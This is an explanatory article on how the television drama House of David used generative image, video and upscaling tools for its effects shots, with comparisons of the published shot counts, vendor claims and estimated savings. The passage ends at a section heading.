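# Generative AI in Amazon's House of David and its use as a precedent for Amazon MGM's AI Studio

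## What is House of David, and how are large scenes normally made?

*House of David* is an American television drama about the rise of the biblical King David. The production company Wonder Project makes it with Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film and television arm. Its makers produced some of its largest scenes with generative AI, software that creates images, video or sound from text prompts, pictures or existing footage. In February 2026, Amazon's AI Studio, which builds AI production tools, cited the series as an example of how film-makers could use the technology, according to *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026), a Reuters story published by Interaksyon.

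### The series and its makers

The story opens on the outskirts of Bethlehem around 1000 BC. David (Michael Iskander) is a teenage shepherd and harpist. The prophet Samuel anoints him as the next king of Israel while King Saul is losing his mind. The first season builds to David's fight with the giant Goliath, and the second follows him as a commander in Saul's army during a long war with the Philistines. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘House of David’ isn’t just a religious show, exec producers say*, the series' creator, Jon Erwin, said the plot comes mainly from three chapters of the First Book of Samuel. Those chapters call for armies and a giant, which are expensive to film. Erwin recalled in the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* that when he pitched the show, executives told him to "come up with a smaller idea".

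Erwin had already directed Christian films that did well in cinemas, including *I Can Only Imagine* and *Jesus Revolution*. He and Jon Gunn are the series' co-showrunners, which means they share day-to-day creative charge of it, and both also write, direct and produce. TheWrap's *Faith-Based Studio Wonder Project to Launch Prime Video Streaming Service* credits both men as creators, while other accounts credit Erwin alone.

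Erwin founded Wonder Project with Kelly Merryman Hoogstraten, a former YouTube and Netflix executive, to make films and series for what the company calls the faith and values audience. They announced the company in late 2023, and Amazon ordered *House of David* for Prime Video a few weeks later, according to Deseret News. Erwin had considered making the series independently. He told the Los Angeles Times that Amazon supplied the resources and still let his side "be in control of the material". So the film-makers who chose to try generative AI worked for an outside company backed by a large studio.

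They filmed the first season mostly in Greece, south of Athens, where Erwin wanted the landscape to provide the scale. Shortly before the premiere, he described the show to the Los Angeles Times as "a love letter to an older way of making things". He praised practical effects, which a crew creates physically on set, and forced perspective, in which one actor stands nearer the camera so that he looks larger than another. The newspaper reported that the two producers had chosen to stage the Goliath fight without extensive special effects. Although the show later became famous as an AI production, the season combined both approaches. The actors and most of the locations were real, and Erwin used software when neither could give him the picture he wanted.

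Prime Video released the first three of the first season's eight episodes on 27 February 2025 and the last on 3 April. The eight-episode second season began on 5 October 2025 on Wonder Project's new paid channel, which viewers in the United States could add to Prime Video for $8.99 a month. Albert Cheng, who now leads the AI Studio, was then head of Prime Video in the United States and welcomed the channel in Wonder Project's launch announcement (2025). Erwin explained in Christianity Today's *Amazon’s New Streaming Channel Has Both ‘House of David’ and ‘Sherlock’* (2025) that he had wanted such a channel before Amazon approved the series and had always meant the series to draw subscribers to it. Other Prime subscribers got the second season on 27 March 2026.

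The two companies announced a third season on 10 July 2026, according to Movieguide's *HOUSE OF DAVID Renewed for Season 3 After More Than 40 Million*, and on 18 September Wonder Project (2026) said that filming had begun in Greece and that this season would be the last. AV Club's *The House Of David is closing up shop* (2026) reported the producers' explanation that they had always planned three seasons. Erwin's comments to Christianity Today eleven months earlier support this explanation. He described a trilogy that would take David from shepherd to warrior to king, and he was also considering a second trilogy about David's later life, with a different cast.

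### Building an army the usual way

The oldest way to put a crowd or a city on screen is to hire the people or build the set. In 1926 Cecil B. DeMille hired hundreds of workers to build a set of Jerusalem for *The King of Kings*. Since the 1990s productions have relied instead on visual effects (VFX), which are picture elements that artists create or alter after filming or separately from it, traditionally with 3D computer graphics. Productions count this work in shots. A shot is one continuous piece of picture between two cuts.

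At 24 frames a second, a five-second shot of a soldier in front of an army of thousands is 120 pictures, and the army has to look convincing in all of them.

The work starts with the plate, the filmed footage to which artists add everything else. The crew films an actor in armour in a field or in front of a green screen, and records the lens, the height of the camera and the direction of the sun so that the digital army can match them. If the camera moves, an artist has to reconstruct its path in software. A small error in that path makes the army appear to slide over the ground.

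Artists then build the 3D assets, the digital objects that will fill the frame. To make one soldier, a modeller shapes the body and armour, a second artist paints the surfaces, and a third adds a skeleton so that the figure can move. The army needs variations of this soldier so that viewers don't notice copies. A fortress doesn't need a skeleton, but it has a large surface area, and every wall the camera approaches needs its own cracks and stains. Much of this work happens before anyone has seen a finished frame.

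Simulation then adds movement. In a crowd simulation, each digital soldier follows rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbour or raising its shield when arrows fall. Other programs calculate the physics of cloth and dust. A storm is almost all simulation because rain, cloud and blown smoke have no fixed shape to model, so the computer calculates their movement step by step. An artist who dislikes the result changes the settings and runs the simulation again. The computer then renders the scene by calculating how light falls on everything in each of the 120 frames.

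To place the army behind the actor, an artist also has to trace his outline through the shot so that software can separate him from the field, a process called rotoscoping. Hair and moving objects that blur, such as a swinging spear, are slow to trace. A green screen lets software find most of the outline by colour, but it leaves a green tint on shiny armour that somebody must remove. A compositor then layers the actor, army, dust and sky into one picture and matches their colour, focus and film grain so that the joins don't show.

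Late changes are disruptive largely because each stage depends on the ones before it. If the director decides that the army should carry round shields, artists have to change the model and then repeat the rendering and compositing. According to the Miami Herald, placing actors or crowds in digital worlds traditionally took hundreds of artists and months of work after filming, and studios sent much of the rotoscoping to India and other countries with lower wages.

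Reusing digital assets lowers the cost per shot, though. Once a production has a convincing digital soldier, the fiftieth shot of the army costs far less than the first. A long war film can spread the cost of its assets over many scenes, but a television series that needs one short vision of angels, or a fortress that appears twice, pays nearly the full cost for a few seconds of footage.

### Filming in front of a screen

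Some productions do this work before the shoot and display the setting during filming on an LED wall, a large screen behind the actors. *The Mandalorian*, a 2019 *Star Wars* series, made the method famous. The screen usually runs on a game engine, the software that draws a video game's world as the player moves through it. Sensors track the camera, and the engine redraws the view to match the camera's position, so near tents shift against distant hills as they would outdoors.

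With an LED wall, the soldier stands on a strip of real sand with perhaps twenty extras, and the army fills the screen behind them. The digital sky lights his helmet, and he can see the army he is supposed to fear. The camera records soldier and army together, so nobody has to trace around him afterwards. But the army has to be ready by the day of filming. On *The Mandalorian*, a virtual art department spent months designing environments before the crew could load them onto the screen.

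Generative AI can shorten that wait. Erwin, whose new company will rent such stages to other studios, told the Miami Herald that a crew can now create assets in three or four days instead of ten weeks, fast enough to make some settings during the shoot. The figure is his own estimate, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. *House of David* started using the LED wall in its second season, when the production filmed some scenes in Los Angeles instead of shooting only on location in Greece.

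### Three kinds of generative tool

Erwin told the magazine Wired that his team combined image generators, "up-res" tools and video generators "in a stack", with each tool passing its output to the next. TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* reproduced this account. By the end, Erwin said, the team was using 10 to 15 core tools.

An image generator makes still pictures. NYU's online guide to AI tools says these programs create or modify images, typically from text. Many use a method called diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's words guiding each step. A prompt such as "Bronze Age army in a dry valley, low sun" produces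 a picture in about a minute or less, and an artist can ask for fifty versions and keep one. Erwin's team used one such tool, Midjourney, on the first season.

Video generators such as Runway and Kling, which were also used on the first season, produce the movement. They can work from text alone, but productions that need continuity more often use image-to-video, in which a chosen still sets the look and the software generates the frames that follow. A prompt describes the action, such as banners stirring or the front rank advancing. The software has learned from existing video how such things tend to look when they move. It does not calculate wind or weight as a simulation does, so the results can look convincing at a glance but contain errors, such as a spear that bends or two soldiers who merge as they pass.

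Up-res, short for upscaling, raises the resolution and detail of an image or clip to broadcast quality. A 1,280 by 720 frame contains 921,600 pixels, while an ultra-high-definition television frame, at 3,840 by 2,160, contains 8,294,400, or nine times as many. The added detail is a guess at what a sharper picture would have shown. This troubles documentary makers, because their footage serves as evidence. Cizek reported in *Detail Versus Fidelity* that the head of Topaz Labs, which makes one of the upscalers Erwin used, strongly advises against forensic and medical uses. A drama set in 1000 BC has more freedom, because details such as a distant helmet only have to look believable and don't have to match a real object.

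### The same soldier by the newer route

To make the five-second shot with these tools, the crew still films an actor in armour. An artist then takes one frame and has an image generator extend it and fill the empty field with soldiers, so nobody has to model them or run a crowd simulation. When the director likes a version, a video generator animates the soldiers, and an upscaler raises the clip to the resolution of the rest of the episode. Finally, a compositor places the original footage of the actor over the clip, so that the face and performance are his own.

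Erwin calls this mixture hybrid production, which combines real actors with generative AI that makes much of the world around them. He compared it to puppetry when he spoke to Wired. The filmed actor and the real camera are "the hand inside a puppet", and their movement drives the digital world, which is the puppet.

This version still requires much of the older craft, such as cutting the actor out of his background and matching the grain and the light. Erwin told Variety, as mxdwn reported, that the generative tools work when combined with traditional ones. His team used them alongside Unreal Engine, a game engine, and Nuke, a standard compositing program. Generative AI was used in only 73 of the first season's 850 effects shots, according to the Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*.

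A director who uses generated video gives up precision. In a 3D scene every soldier is a separate object, so an artist can turn the head of the third man from the left without changing the others. A generated clip is only pixels, with no separate soldiers to adjust, and generating it again to turn one man's head may also change his neighbours or the hills. The same problem arises in the next shot of the army, because the shields and banners have to match. According to Interaksyon, the jobs Amazon has set its AI Studio include keeping characters consistent from shot to shot and giving directors finer control.

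## What did generative AI make in the first season?

The best-known use of generative AI in the first season is the opening scene of the sixth episode, "Giants Awakened", which Prime Video released in March 2025. The scene explains where Goliath came from and shows angels falling from heaven, which the crew could not film on location in Greece.

### The origin of Goliath

Goliath's mother, Orpah, narrates the story, which comes from a few verses of Genesis and the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text that most churches leave out of the Bible. According to The Bible Artist's *House of David Season 1 Episode 6* (2025), angels called the Watchers follow their leader, Samyaza, in taking human women as wives. The women bear giants called the Nephilim. God banishes the angels to eternal darkness, and humans hunt the giants until only Goliath and his brothers are left.

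The angels have feathered wings, and the setting is a mountain landscape under a dark, rainy sky. Some shots show the angels falling, and others show one approaching a woman. There are three women in all, according to The Cinemaholic's *House of David Episode 6 Recap*. The scene also includes carved reliefs, which the season occasionally uses during narration.

The biblical-film blogger Page (2025), in *House of David (2025) s1e06*, noticed that the sequence's style differed from the rest of the programme and compared it with the narrated opening of episode 1. The difference suited the script. In ChurchLeaders' *‘House of David’ Episode Explores Whether Goliath Was Descended From the Nephilim*, Gunn said the makers wanted to present the story as a myth, and Erwin said the Israelites would have taken Goliath for a son of the Nephilim and feared him for it, whether or not he was one. This was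 a fairly safe place to try new tools because a legend can look stranger than the scenes around it, and a generated mountain didn't have to match a Greek hillside from the previous shot.

The Miami Herald reported that the production filmed actors on green screens and used AI to generate the sky, rain, mountains and winged angels. Erwin also stressed the actors' role in a publicity text, The Movie Boards' *House of David One of the First Shows to Use AI*. But he listed "photoreal digital characters" among the scene's difficulties, so at least some of the figures were partly synthetic.

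It is less clear how much of each angel was filmed. A compositor could have placed the filmed actor over a generated sky and added generated wings. Or an artist could have given a video generator a frame of the actor, and the software would have redrawn his body along with everything else. Erwin's descriptions fit both methods, and the team may well have mixed them.

### From test pictures to finished shots

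Erwin did not originally plan to use generated images in the show. He told Runway, which makes one of the video generators, that his production designer, who oversees the look of the sets and locations, had started using AI tools and kept impressing him with the results. Erwin then tried the tools himself.

At first the team used the tools for previsualisation (previs), a rough version of a scene that lets a director plan the shots and show them to others. Traditional previs often has plain grey figures moving through simple 3D shapes, which effects artists use as a guide and then rebuild in full. Erwin's test images already had realistic skin, cloud and light, so he decided that the team could raise some of them to final quality and put them in the episode.

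mxdwn, reporting an interview that Erwin gave to Variety that month, said the original plan had been much more limited and had grown once the team had approval to use AI. So the tools changed what the makers tried to film as well as how they made it.

A finished shot has to meet a higher standard than a previs picture, which only has to get an idea across, because viewers with a large television can see a badly formed hand or a feather that dissolves into the sky. Erwin said the team finished "some of the work" this way, which suggests that other test pictures never got past planning.

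### What each tool contributed

Erwin told Variety that the team combined the AI tools Midjourney, Magnific, Topaz, Runway and Kling with Unreal Engine, Nuke, Photoshop and After Effects. None of the nine programs was Amazon's. Erwin did not say which program made which shot, but each has a usual job, and a shot of a falling angel might go through them as follows.

Midjourney makes the still picture, which sets the design of the wings and the direction of the light. An artist can then edit the still by hand in Photoshop, for example by removing a sixth finger or joining the best parts of two versions. Magnific then enlarges the picture and generates fine detail, such as pores in the skin and the separate strands of a feather. Doing this early makes sense because a sharper still gives the video generator more detail to use.

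Runway or Kling turns the still into a moving clip. The artist describes the movement, perhaps wings folding as the angel drops, and generates the clip again if the wings bend the wrong way. Topaz then enlarges the clip for broadcast.

Enlarging mattered more for the first season than it does now. In October 2025, well after the season had aired, Kling could generate at most ten seconds of high-definition video per clip, according to Screen International's *How Kling AI is enabling filmmakers to achieve more ambitious visuals* (2025), an article that Kling sponsored. Erwin later said that he had "for a long time" wanted a generator that produced ultra-high-definition pictures directly.

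The older programs cover what the generators do badly. In Unreal Engine, artists can lay out simple mountains in 3D, view them from several camera positions and use those views to guide generated pictures. Compositors use Nuke to combine the filmed actor with the generated clip. After Effects can do similar work and is handy for adding a single element, such as a flash of lightning. Several of these steps are ordinary finishing work in a visual effects department. The generators mainly replaced the slow work before that stage, when artists would have modelled the angels and simulated the storm.

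### Making the shots match

Making a scene was much harder than making a good clip of one angel. Erwin told Runway that "the hard part about the sequence" was getting all the shots to match, and that both the characters and the setting had to stay consistent.

In 3D graphics, much of Samyaza's consistency between shots comes from artists building a 3D model of him once and the computer using it in every shot. An image generator working from text has no such model. It starts each picture from fresh random noise, so the same description produces a slightly different man each time, perhaps with longer hair or paler feathers. Any of these men would be acceptable alone, but the differences become a problem when the film cuts from one to another and the audience is supposed to think he is the same person.

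Settings cause a similar problem. Suppose a wide shot shows a notched peak to the left of the angel, and the next shot looks back from the peak towards him. In a real valley, the crew would turn the camera around and film whatever was there. The generator has only one picture of the valley, so it has to make up the other side. Someone then has to check that the light still comes from the right direction and that the rain is equally heavy. Each new shot has to match all the others in the scene, which is why a two-minute scene is much harder to make than two minutes of unrelated clips.

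Artists can keep a character's appearance more consistent by using an approved picture as a reference for later ones. Image-to-video helps because the clip starts from a picture they have already checked, although the likeness may change when the character turns and the software has to generate his back, which the picture doesn't show. Using filmed actors also helps, because a real face stays the same from one shot to the next.

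Keeping the camera still also helps. In an anniversary post by Kling AI (2026), a creator who worked on the fallen-angel scene recalled generating "highly detailed static shots with extremely specific motion". When the camera doesn't move, the software has to generate little new scenery, and a compositor doesn't have to reconstruct the camera's path before adding an actor.

The team's use of both Runway and Kling was another source of mismatch. The two models were trained differently, and their clips can differ in contrast or in how cloth and hair move. Colour correction and added film grain can hide some of these differences. Much of the remaining work is selection, in which artists generate many clips and discard most of them.

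### Why rain and feathers suited the tools

Erwin, a former animator, told Runway that AI tools handled water, smoke and wind "far better than any other VFX tool I've ever used". He called this physics simulation, but the generators only imitate how rain looks. His remark makes more sense as a judgement of the picture, which is what matters in a television drama. Simulation is still safer when water has to do something exact, such as fill a particular jar.

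Smoke and rain also largely avoid the matching problem, because the randomness that makes a character hard to repeat matters little for them. Viewers notice if Samyaza's nose changes between two shots, but not if the smoke behind him has a new shape, since real smoke would have changed too. Rain and darkness probably also helped with the joins, since they hide distant detail and soften the edge between an actor and his background.

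Feathers are also difficult to build in 3D. An artist has to lay hundreds of them in overlapping rows, make them slide over one another as the wing folds, and keep them from passing through each other when the wind moves them. "Just the asset build alone would have taken forever," Erwin said. A video generator produces the wing as a pattern of pixels, so the number of feathers doesn't affect how long it takes.

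A detailed digital wing would also have been expensive for the angels' short time on screen. Erwin says the AI tools saved months of work on this scene alone.

### How many shots used AI

Reports differ slightly on the season's total of generative AI shots. The Allard School of Law counts 73 out of 850 effects shots, a figure it took from a video in which Erwin discusses the work. He gave the same number in February 2026 at NATPE Global, a television industry conference in Miami, according to Chattaway's *Newsbites*. mxdwn's report of the Variety interview gives 72, and the Miami Herald rounds the total to 70.

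The two counts may differ by one because they use different definitions. mxdwn counted shots that "involve the use of AI", which could include a filmed shot with a generated sky, while Chattaway's source referred to "AI-generated shots". Neither phrase sets a minimum for how much of the picture the software must have made. The higher count is 8.6 per cent of the effects shots, and the lower is 8.5 per cent.

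The AI shots make up a much smaller share of everything on screen, because many shots in the season had no visual effects. Runway puts the running time of the eight episodes at 432 minutes. If the 73 shots averaged five seconds each, they would fill about six minutes, or 1.4 per cent of the season. At ten seconds each, they would fill about twelve minutes. These counts cover the whole season, so they don't show how many of the 73 shots belong to the Goliath scene.

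The other 777 effects shots used older methods. That is a lot of computer work for a series whose makers had said they didn't want to rely on it. In The Christian Post's *‘House of David’ clip reveals epic battle scene between David and Goliath*, published around the premiere, Gunn said he and Erwin did not want a show built on computer graphics and wanted the earth, trees and landscapes to be real. Erwin said in the same clip the production was "out in the elements".

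The season averaged 106 effects shots per episode, so it did depend on computer graphics. Gunn's statement is more accurate as a description of where the actors stood. The crew filmed David and Goliath's fight outdoors on real ground, and effects artists then added to the footage. The exception is the origin scene, where even the mountains were generated. It is also the only scene where a real landscape was of limited use, because its story begins in heaven.

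### Who takes the credit

Runway and Kling compete to sell video generators, and both advertise their work on the series. Runway's account is a customer story that names no other generator and ends by inviting readers to contact its sales team. Its introduction says the film-makers brought complex scenes from episode 6 to life "in minutes", but Erwin says later in the story that the origin scene took a couple of weeks.

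Kling's claims about its role have grown over time. The sponsored article in Screen International called it "one of the many AI tools" on the production. On 20 May 2026, Kling AI (2026) said in a press release that it had generated "the vast majority" of the production shots in both seasons. This cannot be literally true of the first season, in which most shots contained no generative AI, so the company presumably meant the AI shots. Six days later, Kling AI (2026) posted a quotation from Erwin calling its software "the dominant force" behind the two seasons. The creator in Kling's anniversary post said that other models could not match the software's quality at the time.

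Erwin has praised both Runway and Kling in the companies' publicity, so his statements don't settle the matter. Versions of one remark appear in advertising for both. Runway quotes him as saying that "Runway's tools allowed us to create these photoreal visuals" within a budget and schedule the production could manage. mxdwn took nearly the same sentence from the Variety interview, but with "(AI)" as the subject, and the brackets show that mxdwn supplied the word. The article that Kling sponsored used a shorter version about AI in general.

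A third company, Vu Technologies (2025), supplied LED walls for the second season. Its press release names Runway's Gen-3 Alpha as an image-to-video tool used that season and does not mention Kling. The release also includes Erwin's comments on the Goliath scene, which is from the first season, so a reader could easily credit the company's second-season equipment with that scene.

Both suppliers could be describing real work. The team may have used Runway for some shots and Kling for others, or tried the same still in both and kept the better clip. A list of which program made each shot would show which company contributed more, but neither company includes one in its publicity. Erwin included both generators in the workflow he listed for Variety, before most of this advertising appeared, but did not rank them.

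## How did the second season use AI for battles and landscapes?

In the second season, AI shots moved from a self-contained legend into the ordinary action of the series. Editors cut generated shots of soldiers, horses and hills in among footage of real ones, so a generated cavalry charge had to look as if the crew had filmed it. This was a stricter requirement than for a fallen angel, which could look odd. Christianity Today's review, *‘House of David’ Season 2* (2025), described the season as "grounded" after the fantasy of the first.

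### The opening battle

The season starts where the first ended, with Goliath dead and David on a plain between two armies about to clash. He has no military experience and no uniform. The fighting dominates the first episode, listed as "A Tale of Two Swords" on Prime Video's series page, *House of David* (2026). In TV Insider's *‘House of David’*, Gunn called it "a 40-minute battle" and said that almost every episode of the season has a battle. Later fighting includes Edomite raids on the Israelites and Israelite raids on the Philistines.

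Erwin wanted to show armies on an unprecedented scale. He told the Miami Herald that the Bible describes 100,000 people on each side and that film-makers had never had the resources to show them. The chapter about Goliath's death, 1 Samuel 17, gives no number for either army, so the figure reflects Erwin's ambition more than the text. The newspaper reported that AI expanded the crowds to thousands, work that extras or effects artists would once have done.

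"In minutes, you can have an army of 10,000," Erwin told Runway. He can only mean the time it takes to generate a clip, because artists still have to pick a good version, enlarge it and match it to the rest of the battle.

Gunn didn't mention AI when he described the same battles to TV Insider. He credited stunt performers, choreographers and horse specialists, and said the assistant director found three hours a day for the battles, or as much as two solid weeks on the battlefield. He was probably describing the performers close to the camera, while Erwin was describing the software that filled the ground behind them.

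Gunn also said the production "almost never had a blue screen" on set. The season could still have had many effects, since rotoscoping and LED walls don't need a blue screen.

### A real actor in a generated crowd

In remarks to Wired that TheWrap reproduced, Erwin explained his puppet comparison by describing a production that can only afford "a certain scale to the frame". The director films a real actor at that scale, like the hand inside a puppet, and artists enlarge the world around him.

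In a battle, everything David touches should be real. The crew films Iskander and perhaps a dozen stunt performers on a slope, so the shields, blows and falls are real. Artists then extend a frame of this footage with ranks of soldiers further up the hill, animate them and put the filmed fighters back in front. Because the frame already contains the right sunlight and earth colour, the software can continue both into the added area.

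Battle scenes often use a moving camera, which makes them harder to generate because a video generator working from a still picture only approximates the movement an artist asks for. Shots with a fixed camera avoid this problem.

When the camera has to move, a crew can use a robotic rig that repeats a movement exactly. The crew can film the actors, clear the set and repeat the shot, giving artists a clean background that lines up with the first recording. Vu Technologies, which supplied the season's LED walls, listed equipment from Mark Roberts Motion Control, a maker of such rigs.

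The trade newsletter VP Land reported in October 2025 that the team also used style transfer, in which software redraws footage in the style of a reference picture while keeping the original layout and movement. For example, an artist could animate an army of rough grey 3D figures that moves correctly with the camera, then have the software redraw the figures as Philistines. This restores some of the control a director loses with generated video, because the figures stay where the artist put them. VP Land also mentioned "AI-generated bases", presumably generated pictures or clips that artists built on with traditional effects, but didn't say which shots used which method.

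The puppet comparison suits the way a shot is made, since the performance comes first and the artists fit the world to it. It suits the software less well, because a generated army does not respond to the actor as a puppet does to a hand. If David shouts an order and the soldiers behind him move half a second too early, an artist has to retime the clip or generate a new one.

Kling's motion control feature is closer to real puppetry, because it copies a filmed person's movement onto a generated figure. In a post by Kling AI in May 2026, Erwin said the feature helps preserve actors' emotions. He spoke in the present tense, seven months after the second season began, so he may have been describing later work.

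### A digital second unit

Some of the season's AI shots had no actors in them. Large productions often have a second unit, a smaller crew that films whatever doesn't need the main cast, such as landscapes, distant riders or a close-up of a hand on a sword. VP Land described the generative work on *House of David* as a parallel "digital second unit". Artists generated whole shots, and editors placed them between live-action ones.

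VP Land's examples include close-ups of horses. To film a galloping horse from a few feet away, a crew needs a trained animal, a camera vehicle and safe ground, for a shot that may last a second. A generated close-up needs none of these. It also mostly avoids the problem of consistency, because viewers are unlikely to notice if an unnamed Philistine's horse changes between shots, though they would notice a change in David's face. A tight frame can leave out the legs, which video generators sometimes tangle. The production still filmed real horses, and the generated shots supplemented that footage.

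Other press accounts of the season mention stone fortresses, burning hillsides and mountain views. A wide shot of a fortress shows viewers where a scene takes place, so the actors can perform it on a small set with one convincing wall. The fortress is the hardest of the three to repeat because a second view needs the same towers in the same places. Fire suits the tools for the same reason as the first season's smoke and rain, and a crew can't easily set fire to a Greek hillside. Mountains hardly move, so there are few chances for errors in a generated view of them.

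A fully generated shot has to match the live-action shots on either side of it. Gunn said in Nerdtropolis' *Jon Gunn on Expanding the Epic World of House of David* that the crew kept filming through rain and wind. If David is fighting in a downpour, a generated horse charging in the next shot has to be wet. Artists can make a generated shot after the editor has assembled the scene, so an editor who finds that a battle never shows where the enemy cavalry came from can ask for the missing shot without a reshoot in Greece.

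This was useful because the schedule was short. Gunn told Nerdtropolis that he was already shooting the second season when the first aired. McCarty reported in *HOUSE OF DAVID Cast Already Hard at Work on Season 2* that Erwin had posted a video of the costumed cast in Greece in Easter week of 2025. The season premiered on 5 October, 24 weeks after Easter Sunday (20 April), and its longest battle was in the first episode.

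Jeff Thomas, whom the Miami Herald called a generative AI film-maker, directed two of the season's eight episodes and put the cost of each episode at under $5 million. A director who knows the tools can decide on set what to film and what to leave for an artist to generate. On the first season, Erwin had been learning what the tools could do as he went along.

### From Greek hills to an LED wall

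Part of the second season's filming moved from Greece to Los Angeles. Vu's press release lists two LED walls, several remotely controlled cameras and a 50-by-20-foot lighting mat, big enough to imitate soft daylight over a small set.

Gunn said the crew filmed the battles partly "out in the land" and partly on a sound stage, depending on which made better use of the time. During a week of filming a battle outdoors, the weather changes and the crew loses the light every evening. A stage can keep the light and weather constant for as long as the director needs.

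Vu's chief executive, Tim Moore, said the team making images for the walls generated assets "based on the reference photography on Season 1". Film crews photograph their sets and locations in detail so that effects artists can match them later, and the first season was filmed in the Greek hills.

An artist can give one of these photographs to an image generator and ask for the same valley at dusk, or with a fortress on the ridge. The photograph shows the generator the colour of the rock and the kind of scrub that grows on it, which a written prompt would leave largely to chance. The generated valley is then more likely to match both the earlier episodes and the footage the crew was shooting outdoors that spring. Moore didn't say whether the team used the photographs only as references or also trained a model on them.

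A generated picture is flat, however, so its perspective can't shift with the camera as it would in a game engine's 3D setting. This hardly matters for a mountain range, because distant mountains barely appear to shift when a camera moves a few feet. For anything nearer, artists can split the picture into layers at different depths, or the crew can put real rocks and tents in front of the screen.

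Image-to-video can add drifting smoke or moving clouds to a still image. The creator quoted in Kling AI's anniversary post recalled recommending the company's software for "volume wall background assets during live production". A volume is a stage enclosed by LED walls. The creator named only the first season's fallen angels, but the production didn't use an LED wall until the second season, so the creator was probably describing work on that season.

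Moore also spoke of "iterating changes live on set". If the director thinks there is too much smoke on the horizon, an artist can prepare another version while the crew adjusts the lights. The disadvantage is that an error in the background is hard to remove once the camera has recorded the actor and the wall together. A compositor who adds an army after filming can still replace it months later.

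Greece remained central to the production. Gunn told TV Insider that about 700 people worked on the show there and that the team built as little as possible on sound stages. For the house of David's father, Jesse, they built a homestead on a piece of land they had found. Wonder Project chose Greece again for the third season, so the walls had not replaced filming on location.

Vu's press release could mislead readers about the opening battle because it applies Erwin's remark about the Goliath scene to "the opening sequence". It quotes him as saying that "the entire scene is driven with generative AI tools", but the remark comes from his Variety interview about the first season, which mxdwn also reported. He used nearly the same words to Runway about "the entire origin sequence for Goliath".

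The remark could not be true of the battle anyway. A 40-minute battle averaging five seconds a shot has 480 shots, and most battles are cut faster than that. The highest published count of AI shots for all eight episodes is 400, so even if all of them were in the opening battle, a good part of it would still be ordinary footage.

### Fifteen tools or thirty

Erwin told Wired that the team ended up with "10 to 15 core tools", while the Miami Herald put the number at 30. The figures are compatible because the Herald's 30 were "both traditional and AI" and included tools for sound as well as pictures. Erwin had just listed image generators, upscalers and video generators, so he was probably counting only the generative tools the team relied on. The longer list would then add programs such as Nuke, audio software and anything the team used once or twice.

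His list for the first season had nine programs, five of them AI tools. If the 10 to 15 were all AI tools, the number had at least doubled. TheWrap reported that he had experimented with products from Runway, Luma, Google and Adobe, though these may not have produced finished shots. Vu added its own software, Gen AI Orchestrator.

The tools also changed quickly. "If you're two weeks behind, you're out," Erwin said at the NATPE conference, in remarks that Chattaway reproduced. In Kling's May 2026 post, Erwin praised the company's work on both seasons and credited it with the first model to produce 4K (ultra-high-definition) video directly. But that model came too late for the second season. Kling was still limited to high definition in October 2025, when the season was already coming out, so artists must still have been enlarging its clips.

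### How many AI shots

Published counts for the second season run from 253 to 400.

| Date | Source | What it counted | Season 1 | Season 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | VP Land | AI-generated shots | 73 | 253 |
| Autumn 2025 | Wonder Project to Wired, in TheWrap | AI-generated "images" | about 70 | 350 to 400 |
| February 2026 | Erwin, in Chattaway | AI-generated shots | 73 | "upwards of 350" |
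| May 2026 | Miami Herald | AI-generated "scenes", then "shots" | 70 | 400 |
| May 2026 | Kling AI | shots involving AI | 72 | more than four times as many |

All five sources are almost certainly counting shots, and the changing units are just loose wording. If "images" meant single frames, 400 of them would last 17 seconds. If "scenes" meant whole scenes, the season would have 50 generated scenes in every episode, which is impossible given the weeks of filming in Greece. The Miami Herald used both "scenes" and "shots" in the same sentence.

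The figure of 253 is harder to explain, because it is about three and a half times the first season's total of 73, which contradicts Kling's "more than four times". VP Land may have used a stricter definition that left out filmed shots with a generated crowd in the background. Erwin spoke to Wired of "augmenting" shots, which suggests that his total included them. But VP Land and Erwin both gave 73 for the first season, so they seem to have counted the same kind of shot.

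The figures more likely differ because VP Land published its figure while the season was still coming out, when artists may not have finished the last episodes. Erwin said "upwards of 350" in February 2026, when the whole season had been available for months. The 400 in the Miami Herald looks like the top of Wonder Project's range. The best estimate is therefore 350 to 400 AI shots, roughly five times as many as in the first season, with 253 as a safe minimum.

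None of these accounts gives the second season's total number of effects shots, so AI's share of them is unknown. For the first season, the Allard School of Law counted 73 AI shots out of 850 effects shots, or 8.6 per cent. The share almost certainly rose in the second season. To keep it at 8.6 per cent, the season would have needed about 2,900 effects shots on the lowest count of AI shots and 4,700 on the highest. A season full of battles needs more effects than one that builds up to a duel, but such a large increase would be very surprising on this schedule. If the total doubled to 1,700, AI contributed to between 15 and 24 per cent of the effects shots.

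If each AI shot lasted five seconds, 253 shots would run for 21 minutes and 400 would run for 33. That would be between 5 and 8 per cent of the second season's screen time, assuming it ran about as long as the first.

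## How much time and money did AI save?

Erwin declined to disclose the budget of *House of David* to the Miami Herald, so nobody outside the production can check what AI saved. The public figures come from people who made the series or who sell this way of working. Masunaga's *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* also includes a broader estimate from Albert Cheng, the head of the AI Studio.

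| Speaker | Claim | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jon Erwin | "A couple weeks" instead of four or five months | The Goliath origin scene | Runway |
| Runway | "5 months" of post-production time saved | The first season, apparently | Runway |
| Jon Erwin | Cost less than one episode of some larger shows | The whole first season | Chattaway |
| Jon Erwin | Cost of AI shots "minuscule" beside traditional effects | The second season | TheWrap |
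| Jeff Thomas | Under $5 million an episode, against an expected $12 million to $15 million | Probably the second season | Miami Herald |
| Jon Erwin | Three to five times faster, at under 30 per cent of the cost | AI production in general | Miami Herald |
| Albert Cheng | Half the cost, or almost a fifth | A show made with AI | Masunaga |

Erwin, Thomas and Cheng know the work far better than an outsider does, but all three gain if studios believe their claims. Erwin was speaking as a director when he praised Runway, a supplier, in its own advertising. His stake grew in April 2026, when he became chief executive of Innovative Dreams, which sells AI-assisted production and effects work to other studios. He made the "under 30 per cent" claim a month after taking the job. Wonder Project launched Innovative Dreams with the AI video company Luma, and Amazon's cloud computing business backs it,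 according to Luma (2026). Thomas makes films with generative AI, and Cheng's unit builds the tools that are supposed to produce the savings.

### Two weeks or five months

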